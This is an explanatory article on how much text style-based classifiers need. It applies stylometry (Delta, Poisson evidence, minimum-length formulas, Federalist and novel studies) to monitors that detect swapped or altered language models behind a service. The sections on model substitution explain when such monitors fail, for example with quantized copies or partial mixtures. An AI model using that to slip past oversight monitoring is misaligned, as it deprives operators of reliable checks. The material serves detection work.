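# How much text a style-based classifier of model behaviour needs

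## What is a style-based classifier, and what counts as enough text?

A style-based classifier is a program that infers who or what produced a text from its style, such as its word choice, punctuation and sentence structure. It belongs to stylometry, the quantitative study of writing style, which scholars have used mostly to work out who wrote texts of unknown or disputed origin. Writers can express the same meaning in many ways ("sorry about the delay", "we apologise for the delay"), and each writer tends to make the same choices repeatedly. A program that counts enough of these choices can tell writers apart, provided that each writer's choices are consistent and differ from those of other writers.

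Stamatatos (2008), in *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*, traces the method from Mendenhall's 1887 work on Shakespeare's plays to Mosteller and Wallace's 1964 study of the Federalist Papers, a series of American political essays. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had both claimed to have written twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace relied on the frequencies of a few common words such as "and" and "to". Such words remain among the best evidence of authorship because writers use them constantly and largely without thinking. The output of language models also contains recurring patterns, so researchers have applied the same techniques to it.

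### From a reply to a verdict

An invented 40-word customer-service reply illustrates the steps: "Thanks for getting in touch, Maria. I'm sorry your card hasn't arrived yet. I've checked the tracking, and it should reach you by Thursday. If it doesn't, please reply here and I'll happily arrange a replacement at no extra cost."

The program first converts the text into measurable properties called features. This reply has four sentences with an average of ten words, three commas (7.5 per 100 words) and five contractions (12.5 per 100 words). It also contains 227 overlapping three-character sequences, from "Tha" to "st.". A working system would use hundreds of features or more, but sentence length, comma rate and contraction rate are enough for the arithmetic.

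The next step is to compute a score. Suppose that earlier replies from the same service average 6 contractions per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 5 across replies. The new reply is then (12.5 − 6) / 5 = 1.3 standard deviations above average. If the earlier replies also average 6 commas per 100 words (standard deviation 3) and 14 words per sentence (standard deviation 4), the new reply's deviations for commas and sentence length are 0.5 and −1.0. The score is the mean of the three deviations, ignoring their signs, which is 0.93. This is a simplified form of Delta, which Burrows introduced in 2002. As Stamatatos describes it, the original compares a text with a candidate's known writing on the standardised frequencies of the 150 most common words.

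Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold, say 1.5, above which a reply counts as foreign to the source. This reply scores 0.93, so the verdict is "no change". That verdict is weak evidence, because one contraction more or less would have moved the contraction rate by 2.5 per 100 words, or half a standard deviation. In a 400-word text, it would have moved the rate by a tenth as much. Newer classifiers replace the hand-picked counts with many numbers that a neural network has learned to extract, but they also produce a score and need a rule for acting on it.

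### Four tasks with the same machinery

Attribution means choosing the author of a text from a set of candidates. A program computes the distance between the text and each candidate's known writing, then picks the nearest candidate. If the true author may be missing from the set, the program must also be able to return "none of these".

Verification means deciding whether two texts, or a text and a body of known writing, have the same author. There may be no rival candidate to compare with, so the decision depends on where the threshold is set. Wang (2026), in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, calls verification the natural formulation when an investigator knows only some of the possible authors.

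Detection of machine-written text classifies each text as human or machine. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) treats this as a separate problem from identifying which model wrote a text, which is attribution with models as the candidate authors. Both classes in detection cover many sources, and the human class includes everyone who writes.

Monitoring compares what a deployed model writes now with what it wrote before. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) frames this as a test of the null hypothesis that the model's parameters are the same as at the start, against the alternative that they differ. Monitoring resembles verification, but text is plentiful, because a busy service produces thousands of replies a day. Also, nobody can say in advance how the changed model will write, so the classifier may have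 no examples of its writing.

### A monitor of 40-word replies

A company might run its customer-service agent on a language model and use a behavioural monitor to detect when someone has swapped or altered that model. The monitor would analyse the agent's replies, each about 40 words long.

Such changes are routine. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe a card-support agent at Nubank, a bank with a large business in Brazil, whose successive versions ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A live trial then tested an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, as a replacement. The move to GPT-5.1 came with new prompt rules for concise responses, so both the new model and the new rules could have changed the style of the replies.

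Nubank knew about its own changes, but other changes happen by accident. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the output of Anthropic's Claude models, and InfoQ (2025) reported that this looked at first like normal variation in performance. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that the bugs went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some changes are also unannounced. The same researchers queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. There is also evidence that some unofficial resellers substitute one model for another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints advertised as serving well-known models, and 11 of them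 failed a test of the model's identity.

Swapping one model for another can matter to customers even when every reply remains polite and fluent. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B offered on average almost four times as much discretionary compensation as Llama 3.3 70B in simulated airline complaints.

Forty words is a realistic length for a reply, though lengths vary a good deal with the channel. Three versions of a language-model voice agent in *LLM-Mediated Domain-Specific Voice Agents* (2024) averaged 37, 45 and 62 words per turn. Human operators typing in a chat window can be much briefer. Their English messages in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) averaged about 11 words. Support e-mails can be much longer. Agent replies at the British telecom company in *Assisting Composition of Email Responses* (2015) averaged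 221 words and punctuation marks.

The monitor reads only what the agent writes to customers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls this passive fingerprinting. In active fingerprinting, the investigator prompts the model for answers that help identify it, or plants a marker in it beforehand. Active methods can be very sensitive and use few resources, but they require access to the model, and the answers they collect are not the ones customers received.

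### Three amounts of text, three units

"How much text" can refer to at least three amounts. The first is the length of the questioned text, which is the text the classifier must decide on, here a single reply of 40 words. The second is the amount of reference text, which is the writing of known origin from which the classifier learns a source's habits. A company that has stored 100,000 past replies has four million words of reference text, but the questioned text is still 40 words long. The third is the amount of text pooled for one verdict. If the monitor collects 50 replies and judges them together, it decides on 2,000 words, but the verdict comes later and assumes that all 50 replies share a source.

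Published results are easy to misread on this point. Wang's survey describes an experiment by Shrestha and colleagues in which a neural network chose the author of a tweet from 50 candidates. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 76.1% when the reference text grew from 50 tweets per author to 1,000. The questioned tweets did not get longer, so the experiment shows the effect of adding reference text but doesn't measure the effect of length. Another study in the same survey ranked the right blogger first among 100,000 in 20% of cases, but it used three posts for each decision.

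Researchers measure text length in words, characters or tokens, which adds to the confusion. A word is a string of characters between spaces or punctuation marks. A character is any letter, digit, punctuation mark or space. A token is a language model's unit of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. In ordinary English prose, 100 words are roughly 130 tokens, or 550 to 600 characters with spaces. The reply to Maria has 40 words and 229 characters, so by that rule it has a little over 50 tokens. The exact number depends on the model, and the rule fails for many other languages. Linguists also use "token" to mean any word or punctuation mark, and by that count the chat operators' 11 words are 12.6 tokens. Huang and colleagues list datasets whose lengths must be converted before they can be compared. One contains tweets of less than 280 characters (about 50 words), another contains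 texts of 20 to 100 tokens (about 15 to 75 words), and a third contains essays that average 300 words.

### How to count the errors

Suppose testers give the monitor 200 replies, 100 from the original model and 100 from a replacement. It flags 80 of the replacement's replies and 10 of the original's.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of the replacement's replies that the monitor flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
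| False-positive rate | Share of the original's replies that it flags | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Accuracy | Share of all replies that it classifies correctly | 80 + 90 of 200, or 85% |
| Precision | Share of flagged replies that do come from the replacement | 80 of 90, or 89% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and true-positive rate | 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that a random reply from the replacement scores higher than a random reply from the original | Replacement scores 0.9 and 0.4, original scores 0.6 and 0.2: three of four pairs in the right order, or 0.75 |
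| Equal error rate | Error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent | A lower threshold flags 85 and 15: both error rates are 15% |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing classifiers without choosing a threshold, but it is less informative for a monitor, which has to work at a very low false-positive rate. Two classifiers with the same AUC can perform quite differently at that rate.

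Huang and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. If only 2 of the 200 replies had come from the replacement, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 99% accurate. The number of candidates also matters. Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two candidates and 2% with fifty, so the 54.2% on tweets was a much better result than it sounds.

### What "enough" depends on

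Stamatatos considered the necessary text length an open question in authorship attribution and held that nobody could yet define a threshold. He imagined a tool that easily identifies the author of a 100-word text but fails on another text of 1,000 words. How much text is enough depends on the task and, above all, on the alternatives the classifier must tell apart.

The number of alternatives strongly affects accuracy. In one set of experiments that Wang cites, the same kind of feature gave about 80% accuracy with two candidate authors and about 11% with 145. The similarity of the alternatives can matter even more. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested text classifiers as a way to catch providers who serve a cheaper model than they advertise. Earlier work with the same type of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy between different models and about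 80% between larger and smaller models of one series. Cai and colleagues used it to try to distinguish four models from their quantized copies, which store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. They trained on 10,000 outputs of each version, but accuracy in 32 comparisons stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about what guessing would give. An output long enough to distinguish one company's model from another's may therefore give no evidence of whether a provider has compressed the model.

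The substitute may also write only some of the replies. Cai and colleagues describe this case as a mixture in which a request goes to the advertised model with probability p and to the substitute with probability 1 − p. As p approaches 1, the replies become almost indistinguishable from those of the advertised model alone, however different the two models are.

The amount of text needed also depends on which error rates are acceptable. A researcher comparing two models in a lab may accept a false-positive rate of 10%. At a service that sends 10,000 replies a day, that rate means up to 1,000 false alarms daily, and the company would need a rate of 0.01% to reduce them to one a day. It can raise the threshold, but the classifier then misses more of the replacement model's replies unless it has more text for each verdict. The base rate, the share of examined replies that come from a changed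 model, also matters because when changes are rare, even a low false-positive rate can leave most alarms false.

A usable answer for the 40-word monitor would therefore have to be specific. For example, it might give the number of replies the monitor must pool to have a 90% chance of detecting within a day that a named smaller model now handles a tenth of the traffic, with at most one false alarm a month.

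## Why does a short text carry so little evidence of style?

Any such figure has to start from counts, and in 40 words most features occur once or not at all.

### One word in 40 words and in 2,000

If source A uses a word 3 times per 1,000 words and source B uses it 0.5 times, the expected counts in a 40-word reply are 0.12 for A and 0.02 for B. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare and independent events, the chance that the word does not appear at all is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected count. That chance is 0.89 for A and 0.98 for B.

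So the word will usually be missing, whoever wrote the reply. Its absence is 0.90 times as probable under A as under B. This number is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 0.90 lowers the probability that A wrote the reply only from 50% to 47.5%. A single occurrence would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 5.4, and would raise that probability from 50% to 84%, but only 11% of A's replies contain the word.

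In a 2,000-word text, the same word becomes useful because its expected count is 6 for A and 1 for B. A rule that attributes a text to A when the word appears at least four times catches 85% of A's texts and wrongly flags 1.9% of B's. For a 40-word reply, a rule that requires the word to appear at least once has almost the same false-positive rate, 2.0%, but catches only 11% of A's replies.

### "Upon" in the Federalist Papers

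In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) found that the best single discriminator between Hamilton and Madison was the word "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once in 6,000. Under a Poisson model, a 1,000-word paper without "upon" favours Madison by 17 to 1, and a 3,000-word paper without it favours him by about 4,900 to 1. In a 40-word extract, its absence favours him by only 1.12 to 1.

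Mosteller and Wallace based their verdict on the twelve disputed Federalist papers on 30 words, chosen from thousands. They measured the evidence in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that 0 means even odds, 5 means about 150 to 1 and 10 means about 22,000 to 1. Under the more cautious of their two probability models, the log odds for Madison ranged from 5.8 to 21.9 per paper. The total for all twelve papers is about 180 in 24,000 words, or 7.5 per 1,000 words. At that rate, a 40-word extract would yield 0.3, or odds of 1.35 to 1. Even that figure assumes a well-chosen word list and only two possible authors, and it relies on log odds that Mosteller and Wallace thought somewhat too high. They advised cutting them by about 15% to allow for one approximation and by about 9% for correlation between words.

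Even in longer papers, the strength of the evidence still depends heavily on chance. No. 50, with 1,100 words, gave log odds of 14.3, while No. 55, with 2,000 words, gave only 5.8. This was because No. 55 happened to contain few of the rare words typical of either author, and its common words occurred at rates that did little to distinguish the two.

### Most features are rare

"Upon" is unusual in being both fairly common and strongly characteristic of one author. Most words are far rarer. In a long text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion* notes that frequencies fall even more steeply among the rarest words. The law is approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis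 of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 books, and one version fitted over 40% of the books across the whole range of frequencies.

If the most common word makes up 6% of a text, roughly the share of "the" in English, then under Zipf's law only the two most common words have an expected count of at least one in a 40-word reply. In a 2,000-word text, about 120 words do. The invented reply to Maria is consistent with this. Of its 38 different words, "and" and "it" occur twice and the rest occur once.

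Most features occur once or not at all in a short text, so nobody can estimate their rates from it. This is called feature sparsity. If a feature's expected count is below one, its observed rate can only be zero or too high. For example, if a word with a true rate of 3 per 1,000 occurs once in a 40-word reply, its observed rate is 25 per 1,000, more than eight times its true rate.

There is also no clear limit to how rare a word can be. Mosteller and Wallace had an index of 70,000 words of text by the two authors, which contained about 6,700 different words. They discarded every word that occurred five times or fewer as nearly useless. In *TCBLex*, a database built from Finnish children's books, the average distinct word is expected to occur less than once in 100 million tokens.

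### More features bring more noise

It is hard to compensate for a short text by combining the small contributions of thousands of rare features. Kipnis (2019) explains in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution* that relatively few of the thousands of words in a vocabulary may distinguish two authors, and each of those gives only weak evidence. A classifier that counts every word also counts the random variation in all the words that don't distinguish them.

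Features that do not differ between two sources can hide the ones that do when all are summed with equal weight. Suppose ten independent features each have a standard deviation of 1 and differ by 0.5 between the sources. Their sum differs by 5 and has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2, so the sources are 1.6 standard deviations apart. Adding 990 independent features with the same standard deviation but no difference between the sources leaves the total difference at 5. The standard deviation of the sum rises to √1,000, or 31.6, so the sources are only 0.16 standard deviations apart.

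That sum gives every feature equal weight, as the simplified Delta score for Maria's reply did. A better classifier would give useless features a weight of zero, but it has to learn the weights from reference text, and its estimates contain errors. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, analysed a classifier that weights each feature by the estimated difference between the classes. Its performance depends on the total strength of the signal divided by the square root of the number of features. Weak features can add more noise than signal, and Fan and Fan proved that with enough of them the classifier can do no better than guessing, even where someone who knew the true averages could separate the classes perfectly.

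Mosteller and Wallace had already run into this in practice. They chose and weighted 20 words using about half of their papers of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. The two authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the first half and 4.5 apart on the second. The figure for "upon" rose from 3.3 to 3.8, but the figure for a group of words with more specific meanings, such as "language" and "vigor", fell from 2.7 to 0.9, and the figure for the group they had considered most dependent on topic fell from 1.3 to 0.3.

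More reference text reduces this problem. Mosteller and Wallace had 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, which they called surprisingly little for most purposes. A word that Hamilton used 0.25 times per 1,000 words would appear only about 23 times in his share, leaving its estimated rate uncertain by about a fifth. A company with four million words of stored replies would find such a word about 1,000 times and know its rate to within about 3%. But the word's expected count in a 40-word reply would still be only 0.01.

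Selecting features helps too. Higher Criticism, the method Kipnis adapted, tests each word separately and then measures whether more words have small P-values than chance would produce. This lets a few telling words affect the score even among thousands of others. The documents in his tests had at least 600 words. Long feature lists can still be useful, though. Eder found in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* that shorter lists of common words required longer samples.

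### Separation grows with the square root of length

Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. For a single word, Mosteller and Wallace's formula for the log likelihood ratio is

x · ln(a/b) − w · (a − b)

where x is the number of times the word occurs, w is the length of the text in thousands of words, and a and b are the two sources' rates per 1,000 words. With rates of 3 and 0.5, a text by A scores on average 2.9 in A's favour per 1,000 words. That is 0.115 in 40 words and 5.75 in 2,000. Every additional token contributes the same expected amount, so the expected evidence is proportional to length.

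Random variation also accumulates, but more slowly than the difference between the two classes' mean scores. In a text of n independent tokens, the variances of the tokens add up, so the variance of the total score grows in proportion to n and its standard deviation in proportion to √n. The difference between the mean scores grows in proportion to n. The separation between the classes is that difference divided by the standard deviation, so it grows in proportion to √n, and doubling it takes four times as much text.

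The table applies this to the word with rates of 3 and 0.5. Since the two sources have different standard deviations, it uses their average.

| Length in words | Expected count (A, B) | Chance that the word is absent (A, B) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.12, 0.02 | 89%, 98% | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.6, 0.1 | 55%, 90% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3, 0.5 | 5%, 61% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 6, 1 | 0.2%, 37% | 2.9 |

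This arithmetic comes close to matching Mosteller and Wallace's data. For "upon", rates of 3 and 1/6 per thousand words predict a separation of 3.7 in 2,000 words, about the average length of a Federalist paper. Mosteller and Wallace measured 3.8 on the papers they had set aside for testing. In 40 words, the predicted separation is 0.5.

The law also implies that some differences in style are too small to detect in any realistic amount of text. Hamilton's sentences in the undisputed papers averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59, with a standard deviation of about 20 within a paper. If these averages were exact and the sentences independent, reaching a separation of 1 would take about 250,000 sentences from each questioned author.

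### A formula for the minimum length

In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) use this to derive a formula for the shortest text on which a classifier can reach given error rates. They wrote it for detectors of machine-written text, but it applies to any score that is an average over tokens. For a monitor, the original model takes the place of the human writer, and the replacement model takes the place of the machine.

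| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of tokens in the questioned text | To be found |
| μ₀, σ₀ | Mean and standard deviation of the per-token score in human text | 0 and 1 |
| μ₁, σ₁ | The same for machine text | 0.25 and 1 |
| α | False-positive rate | 1% |
| β | Share of machine texts that the classifier misses | 20% |
| 1 − β | True-positive rate, also called power | 80% |
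| z₁₋α, z₁₋β | Points below which a share 1 − α, or 1 − β, of a standard normal distribution lies | 2.326 and 0.842 |
| ρ | Effective-sample-size ratio: n tokens are worth ρn independent ones | 0.54 |

Averaging over n tokens leaves the two means where they are and shrinks the standard deviations to σ₀/√(ρn) and σ₁/√(ρn). For a false-positive rate of α, the threshold has to lie z₁₋α standard deviations above the human mean, at μ₀ + z₁₋α·σ₀/√(ρn). For a true-positive rate of 1 − β, the machine mean has to lie z₁₋β of its own standard deviations above that threshold. The gap between the two means must cover both distances:

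μ₁ − μ₀ ≥ (z₁₋α·σ₀ + z₁₋β·σ₁) / √(ρn)

Solving for n gives the minimum length, n*:

n* = (1/ρ) · ((z₁₋α·σ₀ + z₁₋β·σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

In the example, the numerator is 2.326 + 0.842 = 3.168. Dividing by 0.25 gives 12.67, whose square is about 161. Dividing that by 0.54 gives about 298 tokens, or roughly 230 words. Janga and Zhan checked this on artificial scores that met all the formula's assumptions, and the shortest length they tried that reached 80% power was 300 tokens. At 50 tokens, about a 40-word reply, the classifier caught 14.8% of the machine texts, and at 10 tokens it caught 4.3%.

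A difference of 0.25 standard deviations per token is a strong signal. The word "upon" alone gives about 0.08 per word. Halving the difference to 0.125 quadruples the minimum length to about 1,190 tokens, and a difference of 0.01 would raise it to about 186,000. This is why near-identical sources, such as a model and its quantized copy, are hard to tell apart.

A stricter false-positive rate adds much less to the minimum length. Reducing the rate a hundredfold, from 1% to the 0.01% that a busy service would need, slightly more than doubles the minimum, from 298 to about 618 tokens. That is still about twelve times the length of a single reply.

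### Words cluster

The ratio ρ corrects for dependence between tokens. In Janga and Zhan's example, each token's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the next token's score, 0.09 with the one after that, and so on, so ρ is (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.3), or 0.54. A reply of 52 tokens then carries as much evidence as 28 independent tokens. If the tokens were independent, the minimum length would be 161 tokens.

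In real text, much of the dependence comes from burstiness, the tendency of a word to recur soon after its last use and then disappear for a long time. *Beyond Word Frequency* (Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter, 2009) measured the distances between successive uses of the same word in an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. "Theory" and "also" were equally frequent overall, but "theory" was much more tightly clustered. Its frequency in a small sample would therefore depend heavily on where in the discussion the sample came from.

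*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme case from a comparison of male and female authors in 409 works of fiction. The name "Matilda" occurred 577 times, 408 of them in books by men. Tests that treat every word as an independent draw put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance below 0.0001. But only five books contained the name, and one of them accounted for all 408 uses by men, so the 577 occurrences amounted to about five pieces of evidence for comparing men with women. Tests that compared frequencies book by book gave probabilities between 0.19 and 0.78.

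Character names cluster in ways that are easy to spot, and stylometry normally avoids them. Altmann and colleagues found that words such as "the", "hence" and "supposedly" cluster less than names and common nouns, and that a word's type of meaning predicts clustering better than its frequency does. Frequency still matters, because in *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015), rarer words generally clustered more. A rare feature therefore tends to provide less evidence, both because its count is low and because its occurrences depend on each other.

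Ignoring clustering makes a classifier overconfident. Mosteller and Wallace cut a collection of the papers into 247 blocks of about 200 words and found that Poisson distributions fitted Hamilton's use of "an", "any" and "upon" rather well but failed for "may" and "his". They therefore also used the negative binomial distribution, which allows an author's rate of using a word to vary between pieces of writing. Church and Gale later generalised this approach in *Poisson mixtures* (1995).

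The odds depended heavily on the choice of distribution. In one paper by Madison, the word "according" occurred unusually often. Under the Poisson model, that word alone gave log odds of 9.52 in his favour, or about 14,000 to 1. Under the negative binomial, it gave 2.48, or about 12 to 1.

A single short reply leaves less room for clustering. *A Gamma-Poisson Mixture Topic Model for Short Text* (2020) found no significant evidence against a simple Poisson model in several collections of short texts, which supports using that model for the 40-word example. By contrast, *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts* (Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti, 2012) found that in ten novels the variance of a count grows faster than the length of the text. In *War and Peace*, the variance grew as length to the power 1.39 for the letter "e" and 1.68 for the word "prince", where independence would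 give a power of 1.

With such exponents, no single value of ρ holds at all lengths, and separation grows more slowly than the square root of text length. Doubling the separation that "e" provides would take almost ten times as much text, compared with four times under the square-root law. For a monitor that joins replies into longer texts, the corresponding problem is dependence between replies.

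### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the means and standard deviations per token stay the same at every length, but in Janga and Zhan's own data the means change with length. One detector they examined scores a text by the average log-probability a language model assigns to its tokens. For human text, the mean score was −5.48 at 10 tokens and −3.46 at 200, probably because the first tokens of a text have little context before them and are harder to predict. The gap between the mean scores for human and machine text also grew, from 0.13 to 0.46.

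The estimated minimum length therefore depends on the length of the texts measured. For 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate, the estimate is about 1,100 tokens using the values at 200 tokens, and about 6,000 using the values at 10 tokens. The lower estimate is more credible because it starts from longer texts, but it is an extrapolation beyond the longest texts tested.

The formula also uses one ρ for both classes, which may not be right for human and machine text. *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (2025) found that machine-written text, in both English and Chinese, has stronger repeating patterns than human text in how much information successive tokens carry, especially over distances of more than 50 tokens. If the dependence between tokens differs between the classes, then human and machine texts of the same length are equivalent to different numbers of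 independent tokens.

Finally, the formula assumes that average scores follow a normal distribution. This assumption is weakest in the tails, which determine the thresholds for low false-positive rates. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, gave human texts skewed scores with heavy tails. When Janga and Zhan used a fitted normal distribution to set its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, the actual rate was between 1.1% and 3.2%. Such a threshold is too strict, so it misses machine texts that a correct one would catch.

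Rare features cause a related problem because counts are whole numbers. With ρ = 1, the formula gives about 720 words as the length needed to recognise Hamilton by "upon" alone with 80% power while mistaking Madison for him at most 1% of the time. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 1,430. At 720 words, the threshold has to be two occurrences to keep the false-positive rate below 1%, and only 64% of Hamilton's texts would reach it.

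## How much text have studies of human authors needed?

Older advice about length mostly concerned the reference text. In *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*, Luyckx and Daelemans (2011) cite Burrows for a traditional minimum of 10,000 words per candidate author, and experiments by Sanderson and Guenter, who put the minimum at 5,000 words and found that the amount of reference text mattered more than the length of the questioned text. Some researchers worked with much smaller pieces. Koppel and Schler cut books into chunks of at least 500 words for a verification method published in 2004. Hirst and Feiguina had some success telling Anne from Charlotte Brontë with 200-word texts when they had many of them.

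### Random samples from novels

In a 2015 study, Eder tried to measure the minimum directly. He made short texts out of long ones, because comparing novels with blog posts would have mixed the effect of length with the effect of genre. According to the Computational Stylistics Group, to which he belongs, he drew 500 single words at random from each book in a collection, joined them into a sample, and used Delta to guess the author of each sample. He repeated this with 600 words, 700 words and so on up to 20,000.

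Attribution accuracy for 63 English novels, with the 200 most common words as features, rose steeply as the samples got longer and levelled off at around 5,000 words. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions were wrong. Most of the other collections, which included novels in four more languages, needed 5,000 to 10,000 words. English and Latin poetry needed about 3,500 words, and Latin prose only about 2,500.

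These figures are for words drawn at random from a whole book. When Eder used continuous passages of the same length, accuracy was lower in every collection and varied more from sample to sample. Clustering would explain this, because a word often recurs several times in a short stretch of text, and random drawing breaks up those stretches. Customer-service replies are continuous passages, so classifying them probably takes more text than these figures suggest.

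In 2017, Eder questioned whether a single minimum exists. He took 100 English novels by 33 authors and a similar collection in Polish. He removed one novel at a time, kept the others as reference text, and drew 100 random samples of each length from the removed novel. The score for each length was the number of those samples that the classifier attributed to the right author. He tried three kinds of classifier, including several versions of Delta, and lists of 100 to 1,000 common words.

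For many novels, among them Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, accuracy levelled off before 2,000 words, but for John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress* it never levelled off, even with very long samples. For Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*, the result depended on how many common words the classifier used. The classifier attributed Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* to the wrong author at every length. The group concluded that 1,500 words are sometimes enough, but that even 20,000 can be too few.

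The 2015 figure of 5,000 words is for a whole collection, while the 2017 figure of 2,000 is for the books with the clearest signal, so the drop doesn't mean that the earlier figure was wrong. The two studies may also have used different amounts of reference text. The 2015 procedure seems to have shortened every book in the collection, including those used for comparison, while the 2017 procedure shortened only the book being tested.

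An investigator with an anonymous text cannot know whether it behaves like *The Ambassadors* or like *Catriona*. Eder partly addresses this by checking whether the samples agree, using the Simpson index, the sum of the squares of each author's share of the samples. If all 100 samples point to one author, the index is 1. If they split 50, 30 and 20 among three authors, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The samples from *Catriona* were wrong but did not agree on one wrong author, so their low index would have been a warning. There is no such warning when all the samples point to the same wrong author. The method also requires a text long enough to yield many different samples, so it cannot be used on a single 40-word reply.

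### Networks of function words

Delta uses only the frequencies of common words and ignores their order. Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro (2014), in *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks*, also used the order. Their features are function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which carry grammar rather than content. For each pair of function words, the program records how often the second follows the first within ten words in the same sentence. Immediate neighbours count 1, and each further position multiplies the weight by 0.75. The program then converts the totals into probabilities that estimate which function words tend to follow each one. It does the same for each candidate's reference text and chooses the candidate whose probabilities differ least from those of the unattributed text, as measured by relative entropy.

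Segarra and colleagues tested an attribution program on texts by 21 nineteenth-century novelists. They varied the length of the text to be attributed, the amount of reference text and the number of candidate authors. The table gives the share of texts that the program attributed correctly.

| Questioned text, in words | 2 candidates, 100,000 words of reference text each | 10 candidates, 100,000 words each | 2 candidates, 5,000 words each | 10 candidates, 5,000 words each |
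|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84% | 58% | 67% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 94% | 84% | 80% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 89% | 85% | 49% |
| 25,000 | 99% | 94% | 83% | 44% |

With only 5,000 words of reference text per author, lengthening the questioned text beyond 10,000 words didn't improve accuracy further, because the estimates of each author's habits were too poor. The case of a company with four million words of stored replies is closer to the columns with 100,000 words of reference text, where accuracy depends mainly on the length of the questioned text.

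Differences of a few points in this table mean little. Segarra and colleagues twice tested two candidates with 1,000-word texts and 100,000 words of reference text, making a different random choice of authors and texts each time, and got 84% and 79%. They considered results on 1,000-word texts useful as circumstantial evidence but too weak for definitive claims.

Accuracy also depended on the pair of authors. On texts of 10,000 words, the program separated Henry James from Washington Irving without an error in 400 attempts, but it was right only 91% of the time for Grant Allen and Stevenson, whose styles are more alike.

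The method did better than classifiers based on word frequencies alone. With two candidates and 10,000-word texts, its error rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.6% for the best of the others, and a majority vote that combined both kinds of evidence reduced it to 0.9%. But word pairs are even sparser than words. The reply to Maria contains 12 uses of the 30 function words most common in these experiments. They form only 18 of the 900 possible links, each occurring once, which is too little data to estimate 900 probabilities.

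### More candidates require more text

Accuracy generally falls as the number of candidates rises from two to ten. Luyckx and Daelemans measured this on much shorter texts, and their experiments produced the figures of 80% and 11% that Wang's survey reports. They used essays of about 1,400 words by 145 Dutch-speaking students, all about the same documentary. They cut each essay into ten fragments of about 140 words, used nine as reference text and tested whether a classifier could identify the author of the tenth. For the results in the table below, the classifier used three-character sequences as features.

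The last column comes from a simple model in which every candidate receives a similarity score. In the model, wrong candidates' scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the true author's score is on average 1.07 standard deviations higher. That value reproduces the measured accuracy with two candidates, and the other predictions follow from it.

| Candidates | Accuracy by guessing | Measured accuracy | Accuracy predicted by the model |
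|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 78% (fitted) |
| 5 | 20% | 51% | 52% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 36% |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 25% |
| 50 | 2% | 18% | 14% |
| 145 | 0.7% | 11% | 7% |

The model's predictions are fairly close, though somewhat too low for large groups. So the growing number of candidates explains most of the decline. The 140 words provide the same evidence in every row, but with more candidates, a wrong one is more likely to score higher than the true author by chance.

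Under the same model, a larger group of candidates also requires more text. For 80% accuracy, the true author's score must be 1.19 standard deviations higher with two candidates, 2.46 with ten and 3.55 with 145. Since separation grows with the square root of length, ten candidates need about four times as much text as two, and 145 need about nine times as much. The results on novelists roughly agree. With 100,000 words of reference text, Segarra and colleagues reached about 80% accuracy on 1,000 words with two candidates, and passed 80% between 3,000 and 4,000 words with ten.

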